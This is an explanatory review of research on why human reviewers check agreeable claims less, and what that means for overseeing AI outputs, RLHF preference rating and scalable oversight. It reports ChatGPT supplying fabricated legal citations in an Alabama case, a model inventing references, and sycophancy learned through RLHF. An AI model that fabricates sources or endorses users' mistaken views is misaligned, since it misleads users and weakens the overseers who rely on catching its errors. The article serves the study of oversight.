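# Why people check agreeable claims less, and what that means for human oversight of AI outputs

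## What it means for agreement to escape scrutiny

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and developers rely on it too, because they train language models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers. Oversight depends on people noticing errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, link error detection to how detectable the errors are, how able the overseer is to find them, and how well the available interventions work. Agreement may matter too, because a person may look less hard for faults in an answer that matches what they already believe, expect or want. Such an answer is a congenial output, and scrutiny is the effort a reviewer spends looking for faults in an answer before accepting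 or rejecting it.

In May 2025 a partner at the American law firm Butler Snow was revising a motion in an Alabama prisoner's lawsuit against the former head of the state's prison system. He asked ChatGPT for case law showing that the prisoner's deposition could go ahead while other disputes over evidence were still open. In its explanation to the court, Butler Snow (2025) wrote that he was seeking support for what he "already understood to be a well-established legal proposition". He added the citations ChatGPT returned without looking them up, and they were false. Within days he did the same in a second motion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) lists five bad citations across the two motions. One led to a real case about a criminal sentence. For another, the only case the judge could find by that name was a 1939 appeal over a traffic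 offence. A colleague read the partner's additions for grammar and typing errors, then filed them. The prisoner's side, which had every reason to want the motions to fail, exposed the citations eight days after the first filing.

The firm blamed convenience, and nobody can know whether the partner would have checked an answer that surprised him. But the incident separates a conclusion from its support unusually clearly. The partner agreed with the conclusion, which may well have been right. The support for it was faulty, and he could have discovered this by looking up the cases in a legal database.

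### Four things an output can agree with

The partner held the belief, wrote the prompt, presumably expected to get real cases back, and wanted to win. In most oversight work, these four conditions don't all occur together, and studies that measure "agreement" often measure only one of them.

The simplest kind is agreement with what the reviewer already believes about the question. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside the image. They studied false confirmation, where the AI's error matches the expert's own earlier error and so seems to confirm it.

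An output can also agree with the user who wrote the prompt, who is often not the person checking the output. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines agreement as how strongly a response endorses the stance that the prompt conveys. The stance may be explicit or implied by the framing, as in "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" The measure ignores both whether the stance is true and what the person rating the response thinks. A reply that humours this questioner would get the same agreement score from the measure whether the rater accepts climate science and dislikes the reply, or shares the questioner's view and likes it.

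People also accept AI outputs because they expect the AI to be right. Psychologists call the resulting error automation bias, in which people rely on an automated cue instead of looking for themselves. It requires no prior opinion, so a reviewer with no idea what the tumour percentage is can still accept the machine's number. Because this general trust applies equally to every output, it cannot by itself explain why outputs that match a reviewer's belief pass more easily than others. The pathology experiment gives some reason to treat trust in the AI and agreement with one's own belief as separate influences. Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI overall, a result that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also reports, yet it seemed to weaken the link between a matching estimate and acceptance. If both effects came from the same tendency, time pressure should have strengthened both.

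Last, an output can agree with what the reviewer hopes. An engineer who has to ship tonight may suspect a bug and still be glad to read an AI review that finds none. The engineer's hope and belief conflict here, and it is an open question which one determines how closely the engineer reads the review.

### Why training and oversight depend on people catching errors

In preference rating, a person reads a prompt and two AI responses and picks the better one. The rater can't reject a response outright, so they catch an error by preferring the response that lacks it.

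Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model using many such picks. Developers first use the picks to fit a reward model, which scores each response. In the common Bradley-Terry version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives it about 73%. The developers then adjust the language model toward responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

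No step in that procedure checks whether a response is true. If raters share a popular medical myth and keep choosing the response that repeats it, the reward model fits their choices best by scoring the myth highly. Shapira and colleagues contrast this with training on checkable tasks, where a unit test or proof checker supplies the reward and a bias toward wrong answers means someone specified the check badly. When the reward is learned from human preferences, a bias in it reflects the raters' own bias. One possible result is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to endorse a user's view even when that view is wrong.

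Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise systems that know or can do more than they do. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the standard worry, in which a model writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The proposed methods break a hard judgment into easier ones that people can make reliably. For example, a second AI may point out possible faults, or two AIs may argue opposite sides in a debate. A person still has to decide at the end, and UK AISI lists prior beliefs, limited attention and cognitive biases among the ways that person could introduce systematic error into training. Such error does not cancel out over many comparisons, as raters' random slips tend to.

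### Measuring how well a reviewer catches errors

A count of missed errors is not enough to show that reviewers check outputs they find agreeable less. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal-detection problem, in which an observer tries to distinguish a signal from noise. Here, the signal is a wrong output. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs rejected. Both rates are needed because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

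The framework assumes that each output leaves the reviewer with some amount of doubt. Doubts about correct outputs follow a bell curve. Doubts about wrong outputs follow a second curve of the same width, shifted upward if the reviewer can tell the difference at all. The reviewer rejects whatever falls above some line. Two quantities then describe the reviewer:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
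- Threshold: c = −0.5 × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The formulas for d′ and c follow from placing the centre of the correct outputs at 0, the centre of the wrong ones at d′, and the rejection line at k. Then z(false-alarm rate) is −k and z(catch rate) is d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second gives d′, the distance between the two curves. Adding them and multiplying by −0.5 gives c, which equals k − d′/2 and measures how far the line is above the midpoint between the curves. A high c means the reviewer needs a lot of doubt before rejecting an output, and a negative c means the reviewer rejects readily.

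Suppose, as an invented example, that a reviewer sees 1,000 congenial outputs and 1,000 uncongenial ones, with 100 errors in each batch. In the congenial batch, she catches 30 errors (30%) and wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 correct outputs (5%). In the uncongenial batch, she catches 60 errors (60%) and wrongly rejects 180 correct outputs (20%). Her sensitivity, or how well she separates errors from correct outputs, is about 1.1 in both batches. But her threshold for rejecting an output is 1.08 in the congenial batch and 0.29 in the uncongenial one, so she needs more doubt to reject an output she likes. The higher threshold lets through 30 more errors but wrongly rejects 135 fewer correct outputs, so whether it is a bad trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

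Studies of skin-cancer diagnosis provide real figures with a similar pattern. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, asked clinicians to classify images as melanoma or as a nevus, a benign mole. The clinicians worked first without help, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with the diagnosis and an explanation, with at least two weeks between rounds. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, sorted 1,508 of the explained cases, from 109 clinicians, by whether the AI and the clinician's own first diagnosis had been right. When the AI repeated a clinician's earlier mistake, the clinician kept the wrong diagnosis in 131 of 150 cases. When a wrong AI contradicted a correct clinician, the clinician kept the correct diagnosis in 82 of 146. The lower half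 of this table applies the two formulas to their counts.

| Outputs | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, congenial | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Invented example, uncongenial | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Wies and colleagues, AI matches first diagnosis | 12.7% (19 of 150) | 6.8% (58 of 853) | 0.35 | 1.32 |
| Wies and colleagues, AI contradicts first diagnosis | 56.2% (82 of 146) | 44.6% (160 of 359) | 0.29 | −0.01 |

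The clinicians were poor at telling the AI's errors from its correct answers whether or not it agreed with them, and their threshold for rejecting an answer was far higher when it did. Some of that gap in thresholds is surely just people sticking to their opinions. A clinician who ignored the AI and always repeated their first diagnosis would accept every matching output and reject every contradicting one, and the formulas would give an enormous difference in threshold even though the clinician had not reviewed the AI's answers. The clinicians did not quite do this, since they changed their diagnosis in 263 of the 505 cases where the AI contradicted them and in only 77 of the 1,003 where it matched. The figures also pool many clinicians with about 14 images each, and pooling people whose thresholds differ can distort the measures of both their threshold and their ability to spot errors.

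### Three causes of a low catch rate

A reviewer may miss more errors in claims she agrees with because she checks them less carefully. She may check them just as carefully but need more doubt before she rejects them. Or she may share the AI's false belief and lack the knowledge that would expose it, in which case checking more carefully won't help. Too little effort calls for more time or incentives, too high a threshold calls for a different rule about when to reject, and missing knowledge calls for a better-informed reviewer or an outside source.

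The Alabama partner could have found out but did not look. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where checking might not have helped. Twenty physicians predicted whether immunotherapy would control a patient's lung cancer, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Lung specialists followed 72.2% of the AI's wrong suggestions, and non-specialists followed 63.6%. With ten physicians in each group, the difference may be noise, but the specialists' training did not visibly protect them. The physicians were making forecasts, and the patient's file may not have contained anything that revealed the AI's error.

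Sensitivity can only partly separate the causes. Less effort or less knowledge should lower d′, while a change of threshold should leave it unchanged. But suppose the invented reviewer reads congenial outputs as carefully as uncongenial ones, with the same rates of 60% and 20%, and passes every second one unread. Both rates halve, to 30% and 10%. Sensitivity drops to 0.76, as expected, but the threshold also rises, from 0.29 to 0.90, although she has not changed her standard for anything she reads. If she instead skims the congenial outputs for glaring faults only, she might catch 30% of the errors and raise few false alarms, because a glaring fault is seldom imaginary. Her rates could then be the 30% and 5% of the original example, and her sensitivity would look unchanged. Equal sensitivity therefore does not rule out a real loss of effort, and a drop in sensitivity could come from either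 carelessness or ignorance.

Effort has to be measured directly, through reading time, sources opened or eye movements. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed with AI support. The dermatologists' eyes came to rest an average of 14.2 times per image when their diagnosis agreed with the AI's and 19.6 times when it did not. With explanations on the screen, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Less scrutiny of agreeable outputs would produce this pattern, but so would harder images causing both more looking and more disagreement, or longer looking leading people to disagree. The study cannot distinguish these explanations because it recorded only the diagnosis each dermatologist reached with the AI's answer already in view.

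Confidence ratings help distinguish a change in reviewers' threshold from a loss of sensitivity. If reviewers grade their doubt on a scale, a researcher can compute the catch rate and the false-alarm rate at every cut-off and see whether congenial and uncongenial outputs fall on the same curve. A change in threshold alone moves reviewers along one curve, while a loss of sensitivity puts them on a lower one. Researchers could also test for this difference by paying reviewers more for each error caught while holding their reading time fixed.

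Knowledge is the hardest factor to isolate because it tends to vary with agreement. In a two-way diagnosis, if a wrong output matches the clinician's belief, the clinician was wrong too. In the data from Wies and colleagues, the AI erred on 29% of the images that clinicians had first misjudged and 15% of those they had got right, so the matching errors were probably on the more deceptive lesions. It would help to test reviewers on the relevant facts beforehand, or to give some of them a reference source and unlimited time to see whether their catch rate recovers. It would be better still to put the error in a step the reviewer can check, while keeping a conclusion the reviewer accepts, as happened by accident in Alabama.

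## How people decide whether to believe what they are told

The Alabama partner accepted ChatGPT's citations without looking them up. Psychologists disagree about how much mental checking happens at such a moment. Some think people believe whatever they understand and only sometimes go back and reject it. Others think people quickly and automatically compare every message with what they know as they take it in. On either view, people are likely to accept a false claim that fits their beliefs.

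### Checking the source and the content

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) start from a conflict of interest. A listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect on the listener, which a falsehood may do as well as the truth. If listeners believed everything, speakers could mislead them so often that they no longer benefited from listening. Since people do keep listening to each other, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners have ways of adjusting their trust, and call these epistemic vigilance. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide but also keep an eye on each other, mostly without noticing, and watch more closely when somebody walks erratically.

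Some of this vigilance concerns the source. A reliable informant has to be competent, meaning she has real information on the topic, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Both depend on the circumstances. A friend may be a good guide to Japanese prints, but a less reliable one when she is trying to sell you a print. Judging every informant on every topic takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form very quickly. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which people rated the trustworthiness of faces. Ratings made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit.

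People are also vigilant about the content of what they are told. Nobody can compare a new claim with everything they know, but understanding a sentence brings some related beliefs to mind, because the listener needs them to work out what the speaker means. Sperber and colleagues propose that listeners use these same beliefs to check the claim for consistency, which takes little extra effort. Suppose you think that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. You know that medical training takes many years, so you notice that either Lucy is wrong or Gil is not a doctor.

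When a claim conflicts with what you believe, how you resolve the conflict depends on how much you trust the source and how firmly you hold the belief. If a drunken stranger claims to have just seen a white elephant nearby, you reject the claim. If you thought Gil was in his early twenties and he tells you he is 29, you correct your guess, because he ought to know. When a source you trust contradicts a belief you are sure of, you have to lower your confidence in one or the other, which usually takes conscious thought.

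A speaker who expects the listener to disagree can offer an argument. In one of the paper's examples, Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks Steve does have one, but she expects Andy to disagree if she just says so, so she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy can accept this and then judge for himself whether it supports her conclusion. Sperber and colleagues think that human reasoning exists largely for exchanges of this kind, in which speakers produce arguments and listeners assess them. If Andy had already agreed with Barbara, she would not have needed to offer an argument, and he would have had little reason to test one.

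Even small children show some of this vigilance. According to the studies that Sperber and colleagues review, 16-month-old infants notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and two-year-olds often try to correct statements they believe to be false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before. At about four, children become much more selective about whom they trust.

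### Why a false claim that fits gets through

The consistency check compares a claim with the listener's beliefs, not with the facts. If the listener holds a false belief and hears a false claim that agrees with it, she notices no conflict, so she never weighs the source against her belief or asks for reasons. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, applies the theory to people who learn from AI and points out that a misconception leads them to accept wrong claims that fit it and to doubt correct claims that don't.

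Kubsch gives the example of a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. Suppose the AI answers that each bounce uses up some of the ball's energy. A student who remembers that energy is conserved will see that something is missing, but one who has the common misconception that energy gets consumed will see nothing wrong.

Suppose the AI instead cites the work-energy theorem and blames the lost energy on the negative work gravity does while the ball is rising. This is also wrong, because gravity returns all that energy on the way down. The ball loses energy when it deforms against the floor. A student could know all this and still miss the error, because the technical wording doesn't bring that knowledge to mind.

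So a listener can miss a falsehood because she believes something false, or because the claim does not remind her of what she knows. The Alabama citations seem closer to the second. The partner needed only his general understanding of when a deposition may go ahead to make sense of them, and they agreed with it. That understanding was irrelevant to whether the cited cases existed.

*How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) uses the theory of vigilance to argue that people are hard to fool. Mercier is responding to a long tradition, from ancient Greece to Marxism and some modern social psychology, that portrays people as gullible, meaning that they defer too readily to others and accept messages that harm them. He reviews propaganda, political campaigns, advertising, rumours and other supposed evidence of gullibility, and concludes that such messages mostly fail to change minds. He argues that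 when people do accept misguided claims, it is usually because the claims fit what they already believe.

This is reassuring about propaganda, but much less so about oversight. Propaganda fails if it changes nobody's mind, but an AI that repeats a reviewer's mistake can do harm without changing hers, because the mistake goes uncorrected. The clinicians who kept a wrong skin-cancer diagnosis after an AI had repeated it were not gullible in Mercier's sense, since they had reached the diagnosis on their own. His evidence would also tend to miss this kind of harm, because a message that reaches people who already agree will seem to have no effect, even if it keeps some of them from discovering that they are wrong.

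### Whether understanding a claim means believing it

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, drawing on an idea of Spinoza's, proposed that people believe a claim as part of understanding it. In his view, rejecting the claim is a separate step that takes effort and may never happen.

In an experiment that Gilbert and his colleagues published in 1990, people read invented definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star". Each definition was followed by the word TRUE or FALSE, and on some trials a second task distracted people as they processed that word. Later they tended to remember false definitions from the distracted trials as true, but did not tend to remember true ones as false. Gilbert took this to mean that people had believed every definition at first and that distraction had kept them from rejecting the false ones. In a 1993 study, people read crime reports in which the colour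 of the text marked some statements as false. Readers who were distracted or rushed recommended longer prison terms when the false statements made the crime seem worse than when they made it seem milder.

If Gilbert is right, people at first believe agreeable and unwelcome claims alike, and treat them differently only afterwards, when they go back and check some claims but not others. If people instead check claims while reading, they treat the two kinds differently from the start.

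However, the participants had no prior beliefs about Monishnas to check the definitions against, and no reason to care whether they were true. Sperber and colleagues point out that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, whereas a good deal follows from learning that "Patrick is a good father" is false. They cite experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, which found no automatic belief when the statements, like the one about Patrick, would be informative if false.

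Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don’t have to believe everything you read*, repeated the procedure with statements about the real world. Thirty-six psychology students read 96 statements, each followed by the word "true" or "false". On half the trials, they also had to press a key when they heard a tone. The students probably had firm beliefs about some statements, such as "Soft soap is edible", and weak beliefs or none about others, such as "Tooth paste contains sulfur". They later answered timed questions about the statements. The table shows the share of correct answers about the false statements.

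| False statements | Without distraction | With distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or no prior belief | 55% | 45% |
| Firm prior belief | 83% | 79% |

Distraction clearly hurt the students' performance only on statements they knew little about. The four-point drop for firm beliefs narrowly missed statistical significance, so prior knowledge may weaken Gilbert's effect without removing it. In a second experiment, with 38 students and only familiar statements, Richter and colleagues left out the true and false labels. They told some students to remember whether each statement was true and others just to memorise the statements. Both groups did about equally well, and distraction made no difference. This suggests that people check familiar claims even when they have no reason to, although a sample of 38 is rather small for ruling out a difference between the groups.

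To observe the checking more directly, Richter and colleagues adapted the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of the word RED printed in blue because they cannot help reading it. In their version, 32 students saw three-word statements one word at a time and judged whether one of the words was spelled correctly, regardless of whether the statement was true. On the key trials, they judged the last word, and took an average of 893 milliseconds to answer "yes, correct" when it made the statement false, compared with 744 when it made the statement true. Noticing the falsehood seems to have inclined them to say no, which slowed their "yes" answers.

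In *Can readers ignore implausibility?*, Isberner and Richter found a similar delay for events that were merely unlikely, as in "Frank has a broken leg. He calls the plumber." In one of their two experiments, 67 students only had to say whether the last word had changed colour. Answering "yes" took 685 milliseconds when the word was implausible in its context and 654 when it was plausible. Answering "no" took about the same time in both cases (670 and 667 milliseconds).

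Plausible sentences didn't slow people down when they had to answer "no", as they should have if plausibility created an urge to agree. Isberner and Richter had expected this because they think of the check as error detection, which responds to implausible information but not to plausible information. On their account, readers accept a congenial claim because they detect no error in it.

Richter and colleagues had earlier reported some evidence for a positive urge to accept. In their last experiment, 37 students took longer to say that the final word of a true statement was misspelled (758 milliseconds) than to say that it was spelled correctly (697). But they took even longer to say that a word was misspelled when the statement was false (790 milliseconds), so true statements did not slow these answers in the comparison that Isberner and Richter treat as critical.

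The effect extends to opinions. In *That's My Truth*, Gilead, Sela and Maril (2019) asked people to judge quickly whether statements of opinion were grammatical, and then to rate how much they agreed with them. The team wrote 88 statements in Hebrew about politics, personal tastes and social matters, according to The Psychologist. People more readily confirmed that a statement was grammatical when they shared the opinion. Agreement may have made confirming easier, disagreement may have made it harder, or both.

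None of these delays measures scrutiny, because a reader can check a claim without noticing anything odd, or notice something odd and let it go. But sensing a conflict gives her a reason to start checking, and a false claim she finds agreeable doesn't give her that reason.

Richter and colleagues think Gilbert's model still applies when people have little relevant knowledge, as when lay people read medical information. Many AI overseers are in that position, because the system draws on more knowledge than they have. People with little relevant knowledge depend more on what they think of the source. In the preprint *When Does Source Information Help?* (2020), 102 undergraduates rated statements from competent and less competent sources as true or false. They were more inclined to believe the competent sources, and the effect was much larger for uncertain statements than for clearly true or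 false ones.

### Lie detection and the truth default

Research on lie detection tests how well people judge a speaker's honesty, often with little other evidence. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had to tell lies from truths in real time without special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

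If lies are the errors to catch, the judges caught 47% of them and wrongly flagged 39% of truths. That gives a d′ of about 0.20, meaning they could barely tell lies from truths, and a c of about 0.18, meaning they leaned slightly toward believing. Researchers call the higher accuracy on truths the veracity effect. The encyclopedia entry *Deception Detection Accuracy* attributes it to truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest more often than dishonest.

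Because of the veracity effect, a judge's overall accuracy depends on how many of the messages are lies:

accuracy = (share of truths × 61%) + (share of lies × 47%)

If half the messages are lies, the judge is right 54% of the time, the figure Bond and DePaulo report. The same judge's accuracy rises to 59.6% if only one message in ten is a lie, and falls to 48.4% if nine in ten are.

Now suppose the judge hears 1,000 messages, of which 100 are lies. She catches 47 of the lies and wrongly accuses 351 honest speakers, so only 12% of her accusations are correct. Someone who believed all 1,000 messages would be right 90% of the time but would catch no lies. Experimenters nearly always use equal numbers of truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the implications of this practice using Bond and DePaulo's data. An even split makes a readiness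 to believe seem to cause more errors than it would among mostly honest people.

As a graduate student, the communication researcher Timothy Levine tried making participants suspicious and found that even the highly suspicious ones still leaned toward belief. He first attributed this to flawed or lazy thinking, but now thinks the tendency is adaptive and helps people reach correct conclusions. He named his account truth-default theory, partly because "bias" sounds like a criticism.

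According to Levine's theory, people normally take a message as honest without considering that it might not be. The theory has five main kinds of trigger that can make them suspicious. If a trigger is strong enough, they scrutinise the message and look for evidence. If they find enough, they conclude that the message is a lie. Otherwise, they may go back to believing it. An agreeable lie could therefore go undetected because nothing prompts the listener to scrutinise it, or because she scrutinises it but needs more evidence than she finds.

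| Trigger for suspicion | Whether a congenial falsehood sets it off |
|---|---|
| The speaker seems to have a motive to deceive | Only if the listener thinks about the speaker's motives |
| The speaker's manner seems dishonest | Depends on the speaker and hardly on the claim |
| The message is incoherent | Yes, if it contradicts itself and the listener notices |
| The message conflicts with what the listener knows | No, unless some detail conflicts |
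| A third party warns the listener | Yes, if someone gives a warning |

The lack of conflict matters a lot because people rarely detect lies from a speaker's manner. When they do uncover a lie, it is usually because they heard a confession or already knew something about the facts. In the Alabama case, a third party, the prisoner's lawyers, raised the alarm after the motions had been filed.

Sperber and colleagues object to the idea of default trust. They ask how people who become vigilant only when circumstances call for it could recognise those circumstances without already being vigilant. One possible answer is that the automatic check lets readers notice conflicts with almost no effort, and that they think about deception only after noticing one. If so, the theories are more alike than they seem, and both imply that people will give little attention to a falsehood they find agreeable.

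The psychologist Chris Street rejects the idea of any default. On Street's adaptive lie detector account, people make an informed guess about whether a statement is honest. If there is a reliable clue, they use it. Usually there isn't, so they rely on what they know about statements of that kind in general. Most people tell the truth most of the time, so the best guess is usually "honest". In a setting where people expect lies, the same reasoning should make them lean toward disbelief.

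The evidence on this last prediction is mixed. People trained to spot lies, or who work where deception is common, sometimes lean toward disbelief, which supports Street's theory. Levine says he has never seen such a lean in his own data. The two later compared their theories in a joint article, *Lie–truth judgments* (2024).

The theories differ on how a general warning could affect people overseeing an AI. Suppose reviewers learn that a tenth of a system's answers are wrong. If Street is right, they should become somewhat more doubtful of every answer that gives no good clue to whether it is true, though they may treat their own agreement with an answer as such a clue. If Levine is right, the warning will help only if it makes them suspicious enough to start looking for errors, and they may soon go back to believing the answers.

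### What carries over to text from an AI

The experiments on automatic checking apply most easily to AI outputs. The students read sentences on a screen, with no speaker to assess, and still reacted to the false and implausible ones. There is no obvious reason they would react differently to the same sentences from a language model.

The lie-detection figures are harder to apply, and Bond and DePaulo's 54% is a poor estimate of how often reviewers will judge AI outputs correctly. People judging a lie ask whether the speaker believes what she says, while a reviewer asks whether an output is correct. A language model can produce a false citation without anything like an intention to deceive, so a reviewer who looks for a motive may miss the error. Bond and DePaulo's judges also had to decide on the spot and without aids, whereas a reviewer can often search a database or run the code.

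A person reviewing AI text has no facial expression or tone of voice to judge by, but this may make little difference. *Deception Detection Accuracy* reports that people are only slightly better than chance at detecting lies, whether they meet the speaker, watch a video, listen to a recording or read text.

Readers still form an impression of whoever seems to have written a text. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of meta-analyses, reports a strong correlation (0.59) between how incompetent human speakers seem and how deceptive people judge them to be. If readers judge AI text the same way, its fluency should make them less suspicious, whether or not the text is right.

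This is central to Kubsch's argument that Mercier's optimism does not extend to AI. A person's fluent, confident manner carries some information because misplaced confidence damages the speaker's reputation over time. Developers, however, train models toward responses that people prefer, and people like answers that sound fluent and assured. A model can then sound assured when it is wrong, and it has no reputation of its own to lose. On Kubsch's account, people's vigilance works as it always did, but training has separated the usual signs of trustworthiness from the accountability that made them informative.

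With a human source, a listener can ask who first made a claim, on what authority, and what they stood to gain. A chatbot answer without citations doesn't include this information. Citations supply some of it, but an invented citation looks just like a real one, so a reviewer has to check each one. In a test Kubsch mentions, a leading model drafted research proposals without access to the literature and fabricated 44.5% of the references.

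Kubsch may overstate how little evidence people have for judging an AI's reliability. Developers lose customers if their models are often wrong, and regular users learn which tasks a model does badly. But these facts only help a reviewer judge how far to trust the model in general, not find the one bad answer in an otherwise good batch. Kubsch's argument is also largely theoretical. He notes that studies of learning with AI have measured how deeply students process its answers, but have not tested whether more vigilant students catch more of its confident errors.

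If Kubsch is right, fluent writing makes reviewers less vigilant toward every output, welcome or not. A reviewer may still look into an error that conflicts with something she believes, despite the confident tone. When an error fits her beliefs, neither its content nor its tone gives her a reason to doubt it.

Kubsch counts readers as well calibrated if they trust a claim that their knowledge gives them no reason to doubt, even when the claim turns out to be false. By that standard, a reviewer who accepts such a claim may have done nothing wrong. The standard is fair for students, who cannot question everything, but too low for someone whose job is to catch errors, because she will meet errors that her own knowledge gives her no reason to suspect.

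Researchers also find it hard to measure how much people check when nobody prompts them. Kubsch points out that asking people to evaluate a text prompts the checking that the test is meant to detect, while a questionnaire cannot detect checks that people never thought of making. Lie-detection studies have the same problem, because their judges know they are there to spot lies. People probably check less in ordinary use than in such experiments, and the gap may be widest for claims they agree with, where the experimenter's question is their only reason to check.

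## Experiments on whether people check agreeable claims less

If readers start checking only when something conflicts with what they know, they should check unwelcome or surprising claims harder than welcome or expected ones. This tendency is called selective scrutiny, and psychologists have looked for it in three ways. Some have measured effort, such as how long people read, how often they repeat a test, or how many objections they think of. Others have asked people for judgments, such as how good a study is. A few have tested whether people catch errors, by planting a fault or setting a problem with a known answer.

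These measures can give different results. A reviewer could spend ten minutes on a report she dislikes, write down six objections and still miss the one real mistake. She could also give it a low mark without reading it. Oversight depends on catching errors, but most of the experiments measured people's judgments instead.

### Time spent on unwelcome claims

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez published one of the best-known experiments on effort. *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, in Decision Science News, describes how they told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip of paper and watched for a change of colour. Some had been told that a change meant they were healthy, others that it meant they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper, so it never changed. People for whom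 an unchanged strip was bad news waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them repeated the test.

In another of their experiments, described in Decision Science News, people turned over cards to learn about a fellow student. They stopped after a few cards when they disliked him, but kept going when they liked him, looking for something nice to say.

In both cases, people needed less evidence for the conclusion they preferred. Bad news is often surprising as well as unwelcome, and surprise could also make people check more carefully. But *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, 2019) cites the 1992 work among experiments that equated people's prior beliefs across conditions, so preference probably accounts for at least some of the difference. The extra checking could not have caught an error, however, because people were examining plain paper.

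Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, gave people a task closer to a reviewer's. They first asked 112 students at the University of Michigan for their opinions on a range of issues. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students read 14 short arguments, one for each side of seven issues, on a computer that timed their reading. Each argument had a single premise and a conclusion, for example that the death penalty should be abolished because courts may sentence innocent people to death. The students rated how well the conclusion followed from the premise, and the researchers stressed that this was different from agreeing with it.

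Students with firm views took longer over the argument against their view on all seven issues, and the difference was statistically significant on five. It was not significant for the execution of murderers under 16 or random alcohol checks on drivers, which were among the issues the students felt they knew least about.

This experiment avoids two problems that affected the eye-tracking study of dermatologists. Edwards and Smith recorded the students' opinions weeks in advance, so longer reading cannot have caused the disagreement. Each argument also matched some students' opinions and contradicted others', so the results are not simply due to some arguments being harder to read. Familiarity could also explain the results, because people may have met their own side's arguments more often, and familiar text is quicker to read. Edwards and Smith doubted that this was the main cause, partly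 because longer reading went together with listing more thoughts, but they did not measure how familiar the arguments were.

The effect was also less consistent among people without firm views. When Edwards and Smith included the whole sample, they found the predicted relation between opinion and reading time for nine of the 14 arguments, and it was significant for five.

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found a smaller difference. They ran two experiments at Stony Brook University, with 126 and 136 students, using arguments about gun control and affirmative action from publications by political parties and campaign groups. On average, students spent only one or two seconds longer reading and rating an argument they disagreed with, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). The difference was larger among students who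 knew more about politics or felt more strongly, at 25–50% of the reading time. Students with little knowledge and weak opinions spent longer on arguments they agreed with. Taber and Lodge think these students lacked the ability and motivation to find flaws in an argument.

If that is right, knowing a subject well could make a person's checking more lopsided. But Taber and Lodge measured knowledge with a quiz on general political facts, such as the majority needed in Congress to override a presidential veto. Someone can do well on that quiz without being good at judging arguments about guns.

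They also recorded what students chose to read. A screen offered 16 hidden arguments labelled by source, and each student could open eight. The students were told to be even-handed so that they could explain the issue to others, but the politically knowledgeable ones took 70–75% of their arguments from groups on their own side. Knowledgeable opponents of stricter gun control, for instance, opened on average six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side. A reviewer who picks sources this way may never see the evidence against a claim she likes, and measuring her reading time would not reveal the problem.

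### Objections to unwelcome arguments

After the ratings, Edwards and Smith gave their students three minutes per issue to write down whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions. On three of the seven issues, the students wrote significantly more about conclusions they disagreed with. The difference was more consistent for objections alone. On five issues, students who disagreed with the conclusion raised significantly more objections than students who agreed.

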